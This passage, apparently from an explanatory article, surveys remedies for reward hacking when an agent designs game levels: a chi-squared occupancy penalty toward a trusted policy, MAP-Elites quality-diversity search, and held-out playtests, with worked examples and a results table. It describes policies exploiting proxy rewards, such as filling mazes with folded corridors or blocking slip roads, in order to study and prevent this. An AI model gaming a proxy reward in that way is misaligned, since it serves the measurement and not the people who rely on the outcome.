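Karwowski and colleagues didn't test the rule on game design, where it would be hard to apply. A 14 by 14 maze has 2¹⁹⁶ possible layouts, so nobody can list how often a policy visits each one. The angle between a proxy and fun is also unknown, though Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgments could help estimate it. A simpler method is to save copies of the designer agent during training and have people play the games each copy designs. The proxy alone isn't enough to decide when to stop, because it kept rising after the gold score had peaked in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

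### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Regularisation* lets the agent keep training but penalises it for moving away from a policy that people already trust. If the agent designs levels, that policy might be a generator that imitates human-made ones.

*Correlated Proxies*, which counts a policy as hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy, explains why this can help. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy and $R$ the true reward, with averages $\tilde m$ and $m$ and standard deviations $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ under the base policy. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

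$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]=r>0.$$

The correlation is the standard one, computed only over situations the base policy reaches. Among ordinary drivers, for example, a higher average speed tends to mean shorter journeys. The correlation no longer holds when a car blocks a slip road to keep the motorway fast, which ordinary drivers rarely do.

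The recommended objective subtracts a penalty from the proxy return:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here μ is a policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of time it spends on each combination of situation and action. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})=\sum\frac{\mu_\pi^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}}-1.$$

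It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does.

As a simplified example, suppose a trusted generator makes a folded corridor once in 1,000 mazes. Folded corridors have routes of 100 steps, and other mazes average 30. Route length has a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.6 with quality, so the penalty weight λ is 5 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 4. A policy that makes only folded corridors gains about 70 steps of route length. Its χ² divergence is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, so the penalty is 4 × √999, or about 126, which exceeds the gain. The more common KL divergence would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With the same λ, the penalty would be only about 28, and the agent would fill the game with folded corridors.

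The penalty in language-model training usually applies to changes in the probability of each action, but small changes can add up over a long sequence. If an editor places walls 60% of the time instead of 50%, each choice looks almost normal, but over 196 edits it places about 118 walls instead of 98, a difference of nearly three standard deviations. A penalty on occupancy is based on the mazes that the policy actually reaches.

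The table compares the two kinds of penalty on four tasks. It shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
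| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than the base policy. With the χ² penalty, every policy outperformed it, though only slightly in the pandemic task. In a fifth task, involving a language model's answers, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty.

If the correlation is right and a policy's penalised score beats the base policy's score, its true reward is guaranteed to be higher too. But a weak proxy makes the base policy's score very hard to beat, because the penalty always cancels at least a share √(1 − r²) of the gain in the proxy, where r is the correlation. That share is 80% for a correlation of 0.6, and would be about 98.5% for 0.174, the correlation between *AAAWorld*'s checklist and its players' ratings.

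Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the original experiments used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which is impossible when nobody can compute that reward. Their method trains the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It gave better worst-case results, but they know of no principled way to choose the correlation. They also found that policies trained with the original method still reached situations unknown to the base policy, because the network that estimated the divergence was undertrained.

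Neither study included game design. The closest evidence in this field comes from the *Lode Runner* generator by Bhaumik and colleagues, which could use only tile patterns found in existing levels. This kept the levels tidy but ruled out any new pattern, however good. A divergence penalty similarly rules out any kind of game that the base policy never produces, because producing one would make the divergence infinite.

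### Keeping the best game of each kind

*Quality-diversity search* allows unusual games but stops any one kind from taking over. Todd and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites in GAVEL. They described each game by 510 features of its rules and play, then compressed these into two numbers that set its place on a 40 by 40 grid. A new game competes only with the game already in its cell, and it goes in if it has a higher score or the cell is empty.

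One run started from 14 games and ended with 185 new ones, of which 130 passed the basic tests. Sixty-two of the new games were in cells that no existing game in the collection occupied, but only 29 of those 62 passed the tests. Expert playtesters made the final choice among the high-scoring games.

A small grid shows how this limits the damage from a wrong score. Suppose a search has produced eight dungeons, two in each cell, and rewards them for route length. The search has no access to their true quality, shown here on a scale from 0 to 10.

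| | No enemies | Enemies |
|---|---|---|
| **Few junctions** | Keeps length 100, quality 1; discards length 70, quality 4 | Keeps length 80, quality 5; discards length 75, quality 4 |
| **Many junctions** | Keeps length 60, quality 8; discards length 50, quality 6 | Keeps length 65, quality 3; discards length 55, quality 9 |

A search for a single winner would keep only the dungeon with length 100 and quality 1. The grid keeps four dungeons, and a person who plays all four can choose the one with quality 8. But that person can't choose the best of the eight, which has quality 9, because a longer but worse dungeon replaced it in its cell.

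The protection therefore depends on how the grid divides the games. GAVEL's two numbers capture only about 28% of the variation in the features, so very different games can land in the same cell and compete. Nearly identical games can also land in different cells. For instance, adding dice that no rule uses might move a game to a new cell without affecting play. Todd and colleagues hesitate to penalise unused parts because a later change might turn them into something interesting.

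With more cells, fewer games would be discarded because of a wrong score, but people would have more games to play. If each of GAVEL's 1,600 cells held a game and each game took half an hour, one person would need 800 hours to play them all. The method also doesn't correct the reward of a policy that will go on generating levels after people have made their choice, because it only collects individual games.

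### Playtests that the optimiser never sees

All of these remedies require independent evidence that the games are improving, which means evidence the optimiser hasn't used. Machine-learning researchers keep some data out of training for this reason, and a game team can do the same with players. One group's ratings can train the reward model or guide revisions, while a separate group plays the resulting games only to evaluate them.

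Using new players matters, as well as collecting new ratings. In *AAAWorld*, the measured advantage of player feedback shrank when the researchers left out people who had already commented on the same task.

Held-out tests need more players than most studies so far have had. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25. A team then needs about 390 players per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two versions. The team needs fewer if the same people play both versions, though the order of play may then affect their ratings.

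The tests lose their independence if a team uses them to choose between many versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and 20 different people rate each one. Each version's average rating has a standard error of about 5.6 points, and the highest of the 20 averages will typically be about 10 points above the true value by luck alone. The team can still choose that version, but it needs ratings from a new group of players to find out how good the version is.

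If players' ratings in a held-out test have fallen while the proxy has risen, the team can return to an earlier version or rewrite the reward. Either choice uses those ratings to shape the games, so the team needs new players for the next check.
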